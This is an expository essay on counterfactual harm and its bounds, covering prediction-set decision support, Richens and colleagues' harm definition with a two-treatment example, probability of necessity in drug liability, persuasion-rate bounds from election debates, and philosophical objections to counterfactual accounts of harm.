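*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that make a person choose an answer from a short list. Harm occurs when someone who would have been right alone gives a wrong answer with the list. People who would have been right alone are always harmed when the list omits the correct answer, so the frequency of these cases is a lower bound on the frequency of harm.

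The upper bound assumes that removing wrong answers does not make people less accurate on average, which experiments can check. Under this assumption, people make no more errors with a list that contains the correct answer than they would alone. At worst, everyone who makes one of these errors would have been right without the list.

For example, suppose people alone are right 77% of the time. The list omits the correct answer in 3% of cases, and in 2% of all cases it omits the correct answer and the person would have been right alone. In another 22% of all cases, the list contains the correct answer but the person would have been wrong alone. The system would then cause harm in between 2% and 24% of cases. Under a stronger assumption, that removing wrong answers never leads anyone into an error, it would cause harm in exactly 2% of cases. No experiment can verify this assumption.

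In tests on noisy photographs, the most accurate systems caused harm in more than 1% of cases, so a designer who limited harm to 1% would have to accept lower accuracy. Straitouri and colleagues calculated this trade-off under the stronger assumption. They report that the gap between the bounds is often large under the weaker one.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that an observer can use the observed effects of an AI system's decisions to bound the harm the system expects them to cause. They treat the system as if it acted on an internal causal model, and assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision. Fairness, which they measure by how much a person's expected outcome would change if that person belonged to another group, is harder to infer. When outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, the bounds on this change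 always have a width of 1 and always include zero.

### Counterfactual harm

For Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, the harm done by an action depends on a default action, such as giving no treatment. Let U be the utility of an outcome, a number that describes how good it is for the person. If action a led to outcome y in circumstances x, the harm is

h = Σ P(Y_default = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(default, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

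where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced. Only outcomes better than the actual one count. If the outcome is survival and U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the average of h is the probability of harm.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

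| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by it, would have survived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

A doctor who looks only at survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, so treatment 1 is better for any λ above zero. They apply this rule to a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. With λ = 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. The model also implies that a lower dose could reduce harm by 90% and the average benefit by only 2%. But these figures assume that each patient's random error is the same in both potential outcomes, with and without the drug, and trials can't test this.

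When the causal model is unknown, they suggest replacing the harm with its Fréchet upper bound, min{P(Y0=1), P(Y1=0)}. This never understates the harm, but it can give the same value to treatments that their definition was meant to distinguish. The bound is min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.2 for both treatments. With λ = 2, each treatment scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 for no treatment. Following this rule would mean withholding treatment 1, which saves 30% of patients and harms nobody.

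Richens and colleagues also prove that, when outcomes matter enough to the person, pursuing a goal that depends only on actions, circumstances and actual outcomes leads to needless harm in some changed environment. The proof uses environments that have the same outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. Such a goal ranks the actions identically in all of them, so the ranking must be wrong in at least one. However, a harm-averse decision-maker can't tell from outcome data which environment it is in, so harm aversion solves the problem only for someone who already has the right causal model.

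### Liability and the probability of necessity

In civil cases, courts commonly ask whether a product or action more likely than not caused an injury. For a person who took a drug and was then injured, the question is whether the probability of necessity, here the chance that the person would have avoided the injury without the drug, exceeds one half.

The two treatments above show how little a trial may reveal about such a case. A patient who died after treatment 1 would certainly have died without it. A patient who died after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of surviving without it. The survival rates alone are the same for both treatments and allow any probability from 0 to 100%. (Richens and colleagues print an upper bound for such a patient, but its fraction is upside down. It gives 40% for treatment 2, which is below the true 50%.)

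If a randomised trial finds injury rates of p1 with a drug and p0 without it, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − p0/p1, or zero if this is negative. This bound exceeds one half only if the drug more than doubles the injury rate. For rare injuries, the upper bound is 100%. If a drug raises the rate from 2% to 3%, the bounds are therefore 33% and 100%, which means the drug may have caused anywhere from a third to all of the injuries among people who took it.

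An interval that contains one half does not settle whether the drug more likely than not caused the injury, and a larger trial would not help. The claimant usually has the burden of proof and may lose without other evidence, but losing would not mean that the drug probably did not cause the injury.

A hidden confounder can make the evidence look decisive when it isn't. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, and 3% of them are injured, compared with 1% of the others. This threefold difference suggests a lower bound of 67% on the probability that the drug caused an injured user's injury. But the users may have been sicker to begin with. If an experiment shows that 1.4% of all patients would be injured if nobody took the drug, then 1.8% of the users would have been injured anyway. The lower bound falls to 1 − 1.8/3 = 40%, while the upper bound remains 100%.

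If the drug never prevents the injury (monotonicity), the probability of necessity is exactly 40% and the claim fails the test. The verdict therefore depends on whether the drug prevents the injury in anyone, a question both sides may have overlooked.

### How many people does a message persuade?

Campaigners face a similar question about people whose choice a message might have changed. The persuasion rate is P(Y1=1 | Y0=0), the share who would act with the message among those who would not act without it. It leaves out people who would have acted anyway. Researchers commonly estimate it with

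R = [P(Y=1 | T=1) − P(Y=1 | T=0)] / P(Y=0 | T=0),

where T=1 means that a person received the message. R equals the persuasion rate if exposure is random and the message discourages nobody.

People often choose what they watch or read, and those already inclined to act may be more likely to see the message. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (Jun and Lee, 2026) replaces random exposure with the weaker assumption that the people who received the message would be at least as likely to act as the others, both if everyone had received it and if no one had. If the message also discourages nobody from acting, the persuasion rate has sharp bounds of 0 and R.

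Jun and Lee use survey data on 56 television debates in 31 elections across seven countries. The "action" is voting as one had told the interviewer, and people interviewed after a debate count as exposed. These people were interviewed closer to election day, so they would probably have been more consistent even without a debate. Jun and Lee find that debates raise consistency by at most 0.7 percentage points and that the persuasion rate is at most about 3%.

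The low upper bound depends heavily on the assumption that debates never confuse a voter who had already decided. The two figures imply that roughly 23% of people interviewed before a debate did not vote as they had said they would. Without it, a debate could in principle help all of these people make up their minds and confuse almost as many others, which would make the persuasion rate 100% even though the average effect was tiny.

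| Assumptions | Meaning of R = 3% |
|---|---|
| Random exposure, nobody becomes confused | Exact persuasion rate |
| Exposed people at least as consistent, nobody becomes confused | Upper bound |
| Random exposure, some people may become confused | Lower bound |

Jun and Lee consider confusion implausible because debates provide information. They also show that their assumptions give an upper bound on the probability of necessity. In the drug example, if users are at least as prone to injury as non-users and the drug never prevents an injury, that upper bound is 67%, the figure suggested by the raw injury rates.

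### Should harm depend on both potential outcomes?

Most of this work on harm uses the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Philosophers have raised several objections to this account, which Richens and colleagues answer by specifying the comparison more precisely.

Suppose Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have liked. He would have been better off if she had, but it seems wrong to say that she harmed him. One reply is that the default action should be not giving him the clubs, since she has no duty to give them. If she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand them over, and withholding them would harm him.

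In another objection, Alice steals Bob's clubs just before Eve would have, so Bob would be no better off if Alice had left them alone. Richens and colleagues handle this case with path-specific harm, which leaves out the effect of Alice's theft on what Eve does.

Harm is more difficult to define counterfactually when a harmful act prevents something worse. In one story, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In another, Alice shoots Bob so that Eve can't torture him to death. The stories have the same causal model, but many people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect of the theft but the total effect of the shooting. This gives the desired answers, but only because they chose the comparison to fit each story. They argue that anyone who measures a treatment effect must also choose a comparison. That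 is a good defence in a drug trial, where the alternative is usually clear, but the two sides in a lawsuit may disagree about which comparison to use.

Causal accounts define harm as causing a bad state, such as pain or death. Richens and colleagues object that someone who steals half of a lottery prize harms the winner, though the winner is still rich. They also argue that even causal accounts need counterfactuals to decide what caused the bad state.

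Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have proposed a more formal causal account of harm. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an action is harmful if it caused an outcome below a default level of utility and an alternative would have led to a better one. To test whether the action was a cause, we may hold other events fixed while changing it. Richens and colleagues reply with the case of an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One sniper would shoot the soldier if the officer tried, and another shoots him because the officer does not. The soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have saved him, so the definition counts the officer's inaction as harmful. Richens and colleagues say they are unsure whether Beckers, Chockler and Halpern intended the definition for such cases, which have several outcome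 variables.

Both of these accounts require bounds, because they depend on what would have happened to the same person under another action. An interventional account would not require them. According to *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud hold that a treatment is harmful when its average effect is negative, which an experiment can establish. Dawid and Senn likewise reject using joint potential outcomes to choose treatments.

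The case for this view is strongest when avoiding harm means that more patients die. Suppose that 78% of patients survived with treatment 1 instead of 80%, and that it still harmed nobody. A doctor with λ above 0.2 would prefer it to treatment 2, even though two more patients in every hundred would die. Defenders of the counterfactual account can reply that it matters whether a patient dies from the disease or from the treatment. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the treatment that never harms, but they cite no study of doctors' choices.

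The two sides should agree about much of what an experiment can prove, because an interventional account would also count a treatment as harmful to any group that does worse on average. They disagree about the rest of the interval, which covers harm that may exist but doesn't show up in any group's average. A doctor who follows Dawid and Senn would ignore this possible harm when choosing a treatment, while one who penalises the upper bound might withhold a treatment because of it.
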